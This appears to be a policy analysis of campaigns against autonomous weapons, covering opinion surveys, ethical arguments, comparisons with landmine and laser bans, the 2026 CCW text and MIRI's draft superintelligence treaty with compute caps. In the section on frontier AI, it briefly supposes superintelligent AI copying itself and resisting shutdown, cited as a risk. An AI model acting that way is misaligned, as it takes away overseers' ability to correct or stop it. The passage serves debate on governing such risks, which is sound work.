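The argument that autonomous weapons would mistake civilians for combatants seems, for now, to persuade people most. In the survey experiment *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read in June 2022 about a UN-backed force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and chose between a drone with a human pilot and one that picks its own target. With no further information, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds that they would choose it. Telling them that the human-piloted drone was slightly more error-prone raised the odds about another tenfold, probably enough to make a majority. A much larger safety advantage added almost nothing, so some people were unwilling to use the autonomous drone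 at any error rate.

A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. Much of the public's dislike therefore rests on a belief about accuracy that a manufacturer might one day disprove. This is unlikely to be unique to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China respond similarly to information about targeting risks.

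### Nobody would answer for the deaths

If a soldier massacres villagers, a court can try the soldier and perhaps the officer who gave the order. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons remove this accountability, because a machine cannot stand trial and it would be unfair to convict an officer for a killing that the officer could neither foresee nor control.

Critics answer that armies already divide responsibility for things that no single person controls. A commander who launches an unreliable weapon into a crowded town is to blame, and so is a programmer who ignored the law when designing it. The campaign bases its reply on how the weapons work. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) emphasises that people who activate one do not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where. A careful commander could therefore launch a tested weapon that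 kills a family for reasons nobody could have predicted, without having done anything a court would punish.

The accountability gap is real, but a government could narrow it by making commanders answerable for whatever their weapons do. The argument is therefore a better case for regulation than for a ban. It also has little effect on opinion. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 57% of respondents in a supplementary survey thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. Yet those respondents were no less likely to choose that drone, and telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use it.

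### A machine should not decide to kill

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity no matter how accurate they became. On this view, a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, and it treats the person it kills as an object, whether that person is an enemy soldier or a child.

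Rosert and Sauer wanted the campaign to put the argument about human dignity first because engineers cannot fix the problem it describes. Some critics call dignity too vague, but Rosert and Sauer replied that the laws of war depend on "civilian" and "proportionate," which are vague too. Others say it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine did the killing. Rosert and Sauer replied that it matters to the victim, whom nobody recognised as human, and even more to the society doing the killing. They argued that a country may lose touch with its own humanitarian standards if no soldier has to live with having killed.

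The dignity argument is hardest to defend when a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. Appealing to dignity does little for the civilians whom a human operator would have killed by accident, and anyone mainly concerned with how many people die will prefer the machine. The reply about society does not settle this. It gives a reason to accept some additional deaths for the sake of a principle, though campaigners rarely put it so bluntly.

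Polls differ on how much the moral objection matters to the public. Among people who opposed the weapons in Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 66% agreed that they cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% worried about technical failures. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found only limited evidence that people who care more about dignity are more opposed. Respondents may sincerely agree with a principle when a pollster offers it and still choose whichever drone kills fewer bystanders. The campaign therefore has to choose between arguing that the weapons are unsafe, which persuades people now but may stop being true as the technology improves, and arguing that they violate human dignity, which will remain relevant but persuades fewer people.

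### From dignity to data

The coalition responded by making dignity more concrete. Its 2022 paper, by Catherine Connolly, defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. The paper starts with familiar cases, such as algorithms that mark students' exams unfairly, flag welfare claimants for fraud or lead police to arrest the wrong person. Autonomous weapons are the extreme case. Their sensors detect a heat signature, a weight or a pattern of movement, their software compares this with a stored "target profile", and the weapon fires if the two match.

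This gives groups that work on privacy or policing a reason to care about a weapons treaty. It also extends the case beyond war, because Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic expect police to use the weapons too, and human rights law also applies in peacetime.

Human pilots also see people as warm shapes on a screen. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes a 2024 warning from the coalition that remote platforms can themselves "dehumanize" their targets. If so, putting a person in charge does not solve the problem. The campaign can answer that a person looking at a shape may still doubt what it is and hold fire, whereas the software cannot question itself. This answer is good when the operator has time to think, but weak when the operator has only two seconds.

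In 2025 the coalition traced the problem further back, to the collection of personal data without informed consent. It described a "pipeline of harm" that runs from that collection, through algorithms that use the data to control people or pick targets, to the weapon itself. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes armies combining biometric, commercial and social media data with their own. Data protection and AI laws often exempt national security, so few rules apply to this practice.

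Privacy International says that biased data, or data taken out of context, makes misidentification more likely, although a defence ministry might argue that better data means fewer mistaken strikes. As the campaign's subject widens, it becomes less clear what a treaty should prohibit. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, says that a treaty on autonomous weapons remains the main aim and that the campaign does not want to be the expert on every stage of the pipeline. The other work is meant to add pressure for the treaty. It could do that, but a government might equally make a few promises about data and consider the matter closed.

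### What the landmine and laser campaigns had

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, asked whether the campaign had copied methods that did not suit its subject. They compared it with the successful efforts against landmines and blinding lasers, looking at how campaigners described the issue, whom they recruited and pressured, and which institution they used.

Anyone seeking a preventive ban would like to repeat the ban on blinding lasers. Militaries in about thirty countries were interested in lasers, which can measure distances, guide bombs and destroy optical sensors as well as damage eyes. Diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, but they treated them as future weapons and considered napalm far more urgent. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986. By then the technology had advanced and some versions had reached the battlefield.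 The Red Cross held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions between 1989 and 1991, and chose to persuade governments quietly.

Blinding lasers were unfamiliar, but everyone could imagine going blind. Advocates described a sudden, permanent injury that no surgeon could repair, and governments could picture the cost of supporting blinded veterans. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and it got the narrow text that it and Britain preferred. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war. The ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so militaries kept the rest of the technology.

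Landmine campaigners had a different problem, because armies had used mines for decades and thought them legitimate. They collected casualty figures from field hospitals and showed photographs of people who had lost limbs. They pointed to farmland that nobody could use and to the cost of clearing it. Studies found that mines had made little difference to the outcome of wars. Campaigners also compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, which most people already considered unacceptable, and published lists of the governments that were obstructing a ban.

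Rosert and Sauer thought Stop Killer Robots was recruiting and lobbying about as well as these campaigns had. It had experienced staff, expert supporters and the backing of major organisations, though still too few governments. They located the weakness mainly in how it described the problem:

- The name "killer robots" attracted the media, which often illustrated stories with a picture of the Terminator. It also made the weapons sound like science fiction, and opponents used this to call the Geneva talks premature.
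- The campaign had no victims to show, and it could not expect a characteristic injury like a lost leg or blindness, because a bullet makes the same wound whoever or whatever aimed it.
- Its main legal argument, about civilians, might fail if the machines improved.
- Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one, so it is hard to stigmatise as a type of object.

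They recommended leading with the argument about dignity and asking for a rule that requires human control, so that the treaty would not have to define which machines are forbidden. They also suggested changing how the CCW votes.

The comparison is useful but cannot prove that better arguments would have won. Both older campaigns succeeded, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the factors behind that success. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, had already noted the lack of victims and the unclear definition, but they thought military value might matter most. By the 1990s the major armies had other ways to do what landmines did, whereas autonomous weapons could help them fight at machine speed or when an enemy jams their radio links. The laser case also fits this explanation, since the ban left nearly all military lasers legal. If military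 value decides the outcome, a better slogan might win over more countries without persuading the ones that build the weapons.

The campaign has changed in roughly the way Rosert and Sauer wanted, although their article probably did not cause this. In a 2019 paper, the campaign had already asked for a duty to keep human control. It has since added digital dehumanisation to its concerns, and its current mission statement begins with "threats to humanity and human dignity", though it has kept its name. Diplomats have been slower to follow. In March 2025 the campaign was still complaining in Geneva that the draft text did not reflect ethical and human rights considerations.

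### The name and the film

Opponents have often accused the campaign of scaring people with its name. Charli Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor reminding people of science fiction films before asking made them more opposed to the weapons. Only respondents who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more hostile, and the reminder strengthened their reaction. Carpenter added on the blog Duck of Minerva that the name does affect media coverage of the campaign.

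The name helps with journalists and makes little difference to most of the public. Nobody has tested its effect on diplomats, but it could hurt the campaign in Geneva by making it easier for those who want to delay to call the subject speculative.

With its film "Slaughterbots", released in late 2017, FLI tried to give the issue the image it lacked. Rosert and Sauer call the film attention-grabbing and widely seen, but its effect on opinion is uncertain. Opposition to autonomous weapons in the campaign's international polls rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018, then stayed level. Much else happened in those two years, and Carpenter and Young's results suggest that most viewers' opinions do not depend on fiction. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer still found that the issue had "no iconic images".

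### Use in war

Autonomous weapons have since become hard to dismiss as futuristic, and few governments would now do so. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Russia has reportedly used the KUB-BLA, a drone said to identify targets visually, in Ukraine. Neither report shows that a machine chose to kill a particular person. Some autonomy also existed years earlier, when the Israeli Harpy could already find and dive on enemy radars by itself. Still, van Rooijen wrote in the coalition's latest annual report that a "distant dystopian future" had become a present-day reality.

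The war in Ukraine also strengthened the case against a ban. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as giving Ukraine a tactical advantage in its defence against Russia. A weapon that helps an invaded country hold out is much harder to stigmatise than a landmine in a rice field. Opponents who could call a ban premature while the weapons were hypothetical can now argue that they need the weapons.

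The worst reported harm to civilians comes from AI systems that recommend targets to a person, so a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not cover those systems. In a submission to the UN, Stop Killer Robots said it was horrified by reports that Israel had used AI in Gaza to suggest people to strike, with minimal human approval because the suggestions came so fast and in such numbers. In 2026 the United States reportedly used AI-supported target selection in its air strikes on Iran, and reports of civilian casualties followed.

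This explains why the campaign widened its subject. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) joined the coalition in calling for an immediate moratorium on basing military targeting decisions on AI of any kind until there are rules. The campaign can finally point to present harm, but to make full use of it, the campaign has to ask for much more than its treaty would deliver.

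### What the polls asked

Stop Killer Robots has paid for several large polls, with steady results. Campaigners use them to argue that the weapons offend the public conscience, a standard mentioned in the laws of war. Ipsos began each time by telling people that the UN was reviewing the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications", and that the weapons could choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how people felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019) gives the results from late 2018. YouGov asked a different question, which Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports. The last row below is from a survey by Jungherr and colleagues that was independent of the campaign.

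| Pollster and date | Where | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, late 2018 | 26 countries | View of using the weapons in war | 61% opposed, 22% in favour, 17% unsure |
| YouGov, October 2019 | 10 European countries | Should your country work towards an international ban? | 73% yes, 13% no, 14% unsure or no answer |
| Ipsos, November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 countries | Same as in 2018 | 61% opposed, 21% in favour, 17% no opinion |
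| Ipsos, January 2026 | 9 countries | How appropriate is an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention? | Lowest-rated of six military uses everywhere; average below the middle of the scale only in Britain |

Opposition in the 2020–21 poll was highest in Sweden, at 76%. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that majorities also opposed the weapons in countries that were developing them, including Russia (58%), the United States (55%) and China (53%). India was the exception, with 56% in favour. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China, India, Russia and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population, so those figures are less reliable.

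None of these questions mentioned an enemy who has the weapons, or how accurate they are. Michael Horowitz and Carpenter argued about this in 2016. Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* described her 2013 survey, which found that most Americans opposed the weapons, including most military personnel, and criticised Horowitz's attempt to show that opposition was softer. Horowitz's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* accepted that people opposed the weapons in principle but maintained that their answers change with the context. His experiment had found that opposition weakens when the weapons are more useful than the alternatives. The drone experiment supports both of them, since people start out strongly opposed but many change their minds when they learn something relevant.

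The 2026 survey is the most sobering for the campaign. Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. People were uneasy about fully autonomous killing but tolerated most of the other uses. The lethal use they accepted most was AI that identifies targets for future air strikes, which is close to what the coalition condemns in Gaza. Moral objections to autonomous killing made people less willing to accept the fully autonomous system but were almost unrelated to their views on military AI as a whole.

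Even the autonomous system scored at or above the middle of the scale in eight of the nine countries, although 61% of respondents had been opposed five years earlier. The war in Ukraine may have changed people's minds. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. The wording also differed, as Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system used against enemy units, while the campaign's polls described weapons that attack unspecified targets. A government can find a survey that supports either position, so polls alone will not force it to negotiate.

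### Describing frontier AI

Extinction is even harder to show than a robot's victim, because any evidence would come too late for negotiations. Campaigners have therefore looked for comparisons. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the danger to nuclear war in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Landmine campaigners similarly compared mines with weapons of mass destruction. But Browne also says that a bomb is an instrument, whereas superintelligent AI could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. The comparison shows readers how bad the result could be, but they have to imagine how it would happen.

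Browne's better argument is about the burden of proof. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says the scientists who warn about superintelligence have no such reassurance, and see no way to control systems cleverer than people. A government can act on this warning without picturing a particular catastrophe, but it has to trust the experts. Browne complains that company heads, who used to admit the danger openly, now prefer to be vague about it.

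"Loss of control" is the frontier slogan closest to the weapons campaign's demand for human control. It has the same weakness as the argument about civilians, because the objection would no longer apply if researchers learned to control very capable systems. FLI accepts this in its statement by asking for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. That is honest, and it means that technical progress would satisfy the campaign instead of refuting it. The risk is that a company could claim to have met the condition. FLI's second condition, strong public support, offers some protection because no safety test can establish that people want superintelligence.

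"Superintelligence" is also hard to define, as Rosert and Sauer found autonomy to be. Capability rises by degrees, and a system slightly below the line might look the same from the outside as one slightly above it. Autonomous weapons, unlike superintelligence, already existed in simple forms when the campaign began. The laser ban worked partly because diplomats could separate blinding from other uses of lasers. A ban on superintelligence would have to separate it from the general-purpose systems sold by companies that see greater capability as the point of their business.

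The Red Lines approach avoids some of this by prohibiting particular uses or behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission. An inspector could recognise such an act without deciding how intelligent the system is. But an open list does not bring to mind a single picture or injury. The organisers would probably do better to campaign on one or two of their examples and let diplomats add the others.

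Campaigners can cite present harms from the wars of 2026, but these support some campaigns better than others. The strikes on Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concern governments using AI as they intend to, and do not show a machine escaping control. They support a red line on AI in targeting, and give the Red Lines organisers a reason to work with Human Rights Watch on its moratorium. ControlAI could cite them as evidence that governments are in a hurry, but a sceptical minister would be right to object if ControlAI presented them as early signs of extinction.

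Jungherr and colleagues also found a reason for caution about campaigning on fear. They measured how dangerous people think AI is with four statements, including one about existential threats to humanity and one about losing control over people's lives. People who agreed with the statements were slightly more supportive of military AI, even of the fully autonomous system, although the researchers had expected them to be warier. These people may have wanted their own country to have such a powerful technology, or they may simply have thought of AI as important. The results fit either explanation, and the survey had no question about banning superintelligence.

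Before frontier AI campaigners spend more money on messages about extinction, they should test whether support for a ban depends on being told that rival countries would stop too. They could describe the danger to all respondents in the same way but tell only half of them that rivals would stop. If support does depend on this, the message should start with the treaty and how countries would check on one another. Believing that AI is useful influenced people's answers far more than believing that it is dangerous, so campaigners should also test whether it helps to say which uses of AI a ban would still allow.

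## Publishing treaty elements before negotiations begin

Stop Killer Robots publishes treaty elements, which outline what a treaty should contain without drafting its articles. It released the first version in November 2019, when governments had no mandate to negotiate, and has revised it several times since. In September 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on an outline with much the same structure, but without one of the campaign's two main bans.

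### How the campaign's outline changed

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch prepared Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) with her law students at Harvard. The outline covers every weapon whose sensors, rather than a person, determine what it attacks. The scope is broad so that no dangerous technology is left out, and the rules differ by weapon.

States would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, for example because they have become too complex for their users to understand. For every other weapon in scope, they would take on positive obligations (duties to act), such as making sure operators understand a weapon before switching it on. Diplomats call this mixture of bans and regulation the two-tier approach.

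The general obligation concerns conduct rather than particular machines, so drafters would not have to predict how the technology will develop. The words "use of force" would cover police as well as armies.

The campaign's position has changed most since 2019 on weapons that target people. The original outline said only that a treaty "could" ban them. Two years later, the campaign's guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, put them first on its list of prohibitions. By 2024 the ban had become a firm demand. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* called such weapons unacceptable even under meaningful human control, because they reduce people to objects. The campaign's April 2025 policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies the ban to any weapon triggered by signs of a person's presence, whether it targets a particular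 individual, a group or anyone at all.

This made the proposal stronger but less unified. If the problem is a lack of control, a well-controlled weapon that attacks only enemy soldiers should be acceptable. To argue for banning such a weapon, the campaign also has to appeal to human dignity. A government can accept the control argument but reject the dignity argument, and most governments in Geneva ended up with a text that reflects this position.

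The meaning of "killer robots" also changed. In 2019 the campaign used the term for weapons without meaningful human control. The 2021 guide applies it to all weapons that choose targets by sensor, including many that the campaign would allow. The 2025 brief adds that any weapon counts while it is set to choose targets this way. This is sensible, but it fits badly with a name that suggests a particular kind of machine.

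### Meaningful human control as a legal rule

Suppose an officer wants to send a drone to find and destroy tanks behind enemy lines. The 2019 outline divides meaningful human control over that attack into three sets of components.

- **Decision-making:** The officer knows the area and how the drone works, including what it might mistake for a tank, and has enough time to think.
- **Technology:** The drone behaves as its users expect and does so consistently. It sends them relevant information, and they can intervene after launch.
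- **Operation:** The officer limits how long the drone flies, where it flies and what it may attack. Little time passes between the officer's legal assessment and the strike.

No single component is enough, and the outline left the question of which ones a treaty should require for later analysis. Docherty defended "control" as common in international law and stronger than "judgment" or "intervention", which a few states preferred. She argued that "meaningful" demands control with some substance and depends less on context than "appropriate" does. The governments' draft of December 2025 kept "control", but paired it with "judgement" and used "context-appropriate" where she wanted "meaningful".

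The 2024 submission turned the components into something closer to a test. The user must be able to sufficiently anticipate an attack's effects beforehand, and must understand and be able to explain them afterwards. This is easier to apply than a list of factors, but a lawyer would still ask how much anticipation is sufficient, since gunners who shell a wood also do not know exactly what they will hit.

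Governments have struggled with the same question. The law professor Rain Liivoja finds that the Geneva experts repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it, according to a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). National policies on military AI mostly avoid the term.

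### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning those designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, states would restrict the targets, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

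This is close to what the campaign wants, but the Red Cross relies more on the laws of war and less on dignity. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking those laws. The laws protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, as well as civilians, so a machine would have to recognise that those soldiers had stopped fighting.

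The Red Cross also wants to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike these, other objects become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them at the time, and that use can change after a weapon is launched. An enemy may attack a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, for example, but the bus may be carrying commuters again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

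The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words. A government that has joined that treaty would find it awkward to call the wording unworkable.

### Applying the definition to real weapons

A weapon meets the campaign's definition if its sensors, rather than a person, pick the specific thing it hits.

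| Weapon | What picks the specific target | Under the campaign's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles, on automatic | The gun's radar and software | Regulated |
| The same gun, with a sailor approving each target | The sailor | Left out |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | The munition | Regulated, or banned if its user cannot limit or predict its attacks |
| Drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose | The operator | Left out |
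| Drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle | The drone | Banned |

The automatic gun fires at anything small and fast heading for the ship. Its crew know what will trigger it, it protects a small area, and they can turn it off, so it should meet the positive obligations unless the ship is near civilian air traffic. If it shot down an attacking aircraft and killed the pilot, the ban on targeting people would probably not apply, because the gun is set to detect aircraft, not people.

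A loitering munition circles over an area, listens for radar signals that match its stored profiles, and dives on the source. An officer who launches one for twenty minutes over an air base with only military radars can anticipate fairly well what it will hit, but nobody can say what it will hit during six hours over a region with a civilian airport. The 2021 guide would ban weapons whose location and duration of use nobody can limit. The 2024 submission goes further and would ban a weapon when its "environment of use" prevents meaningful control. The same munition could therefore be legal in one attack and illegal in the next, so an inspector could not determine its legality by examining it in a warehouse.

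The homing drone uses sensors too, but only to follow the tank that its operator marked on a screen. It can keep going after jamming cuts the radio link and still not count as an autonomous weapon. But if it loses the tank behind trees and its software locks on to another vehicle, the software has chosen a target and the treaty applies. A small change in the code could bring a fleet of drones within the treaty's scope or remove it.

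Weapons aimed at a group are a harder case. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes an American missile designed to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles. People would choose a concentration of armoured vehicles, and each munition would then find and attack a vehicle within it. The missile falls within the campaign's definition because no person would choose the individual vehicles.

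A weapon sent against a tank column that people have already identified may fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon that governments adopted in September 2026. According to a United Nations automatic transcript, the chair of the expert group distinguished a "specific group of targets" that people had identified, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets that the weapon searches for. He said that a weapon that searches for a category of targets is autonomous, which implies that one sent against an identified group is not. A government could exploit this distinction by describing its targets as a formation whenever possible.

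The governments' definition is broader in another respect. The chair said that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. On that reading, the ship's gun would presumably count even if a sailor approved each target.

### What the governments' experts accepted

The CCW's expert group had a mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so it could outline a treaty without agreeing that there should be one. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a rolling text, a draft he revised as discussions continued. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists three more drafts before the final report.

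The December text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It bans using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, and make sure it can be deactivated. Most of this matches the components of human control the campaign published in 2019.

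Publishing its own outline had also prepared the campaign to comment on the governments' draft line by line. In den Bosch held an online consultation with observers, including civil society groups, in January 2026 (Acheson, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) recommended dropping the word "lethal" and warned that "identify" could narrow the definition. A manufacturer might argue that a weapon reacting to heat does not identify anything. The part of the draft on testing and bias said that states "should" take certain steps "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued for deleting that last phrase so that the steps could become legal obligations themselves.

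Some of the campaign's elements were in the drafts and disappeared only in the final week.

| Campaign's element | Drafts, December 2025 to July 2026 | Final text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition based on a weapon choosing its target | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to keep human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement |
| Ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war |
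| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No |
| Predictability and reliability | Yes, by July 2026 | Cut |
| Limits on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | Yes | Cut |
| International law beyond the laws of war | Yes | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Cut |

The last column draws mainly on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected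 by AI.

In den Bosch himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Without that paragraph and the references to design and development, the text mostly concerns what armies do with finished weapons. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, of the Dutch think tank HCSS, find in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026) that the text places few direct obligations on the companies that develop the weapons.

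The wording on human control also became looser. Human Rights Watch had asked in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". When In den Bosch presented the result, he spoke of "control and human judgment", and Turkey's delegate used the same word order. A government could read this as letting software do some of the controlling.

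The final text has two tiers, like the campaign's outline, but its prohibitions mostly repeat existing laws of war, which already forbid armies to use any indiscriminate weapon, autonomous or not. The campaign wanted new bans in the upper tier. In August, the Red Cross had asked for additions so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty that is much more detailed than an outline. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes articles, numbers and precedents. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

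Countries that joined the treaty would not develop or deploy superintelligence and would prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft relies on a measurable substitute, a limit on how much computation developers may use to train a model. Anyone who exceeded the limit without permission would be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

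The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on a computer. The draft puts training runs into three bands:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a country must report the run beforehand to a new International Superintelligence Agency and hand over the training code. The agency can watch the run, request copies of the model and order a pause. If it does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead.
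- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless two-thirds of the agency's council agree to an exception, for example for medical technology.

Developers could not avoid the cap by improving an existing model, because the draft limits further training of a finished model to 10²³ operations. The 10²⁴ cap is strict, at a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a model posed systemic risk.

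The draft also regulates chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but few individuals.

The two limits work well together at first. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size, running nonstop at full speed, would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. But it would pass the 10²² reporting threshold in about a week. The agency would therefore depend on developers' honesty, or on other intelligence, to learn about runs between the threshold and the cap.

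### How a fixed cap loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, an ability that needs *C* operations today will need *C* ÷ *kᵗ* after *t* years. A training run at a fixed cap will then produce a model that would take *kᵗ* times the cap to train today.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes *k* about 2.8, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3.

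| Years after the cap takes effect | Loosening if needs halve every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months | Cap needed to stay as strict (8 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 times | 8 times | 28 times | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 11 times | 64 times | 780 times | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 6 | 35 times | 510 times | 22,000 times | 2.0 × 10²¹ |

An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the cap, would fit under the cap in about four and a half years at the central estimate. It would take less than three years at the fast end of the range and nearly eight at the slow end.

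These figures are rough. Skill at predicting text is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Some improvements may help only very large models, in which case a low cap would weaken more slowly. But the data end in 2023, and progress may have sped up since.

To address this problem, MIRI's draft would let the agency's director-general lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days unless a majority of the council approved an extension. The draft would also restrict some research into AI methods, which should reduce *k* itself.

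The agency would have to lower the limit on chips as well as the training cap. After four years at the central estimate, the training cap would have to be 1.6 × 10²² operations, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach in about twelve days. Each reduction in the chip limit would bring more laboratories and companies under inspection, and a treaty that at first restrained a few very large developers could eventually lead to the supervision of much of ordinary computing.

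The council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none has a veto. The United States would have to let a majority of other governments tighten the limits on its companies, which is probably harder to accept than the initial cap.

### What the texts say about checking compliance

The 2019 weapons outline mentions verification in one sentence near the end, saying that detailed verification measures or cooperative arrangements would help prevent violations. It also recommends that states report on their compliance. The campaign's 2021 guide, 2024 submission and 2025 brief do not discuss verification.

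Under the governments' December 2025 draft, each state reviews the legality of its own weapons and investigates its own incidents. It may choose to share its review methods with others, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Even this worried Turkey, whose delegate put on record, when she accepted the near-final text in September 2026, that nothing in it should require countries to share source code or training data.

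Before any training run in the middle band, MIRI's draft would require a country to give the agency all the training code and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. Inspectors could visit the declared chip facilities, and a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, which the agency carries out because it suspects cheating.

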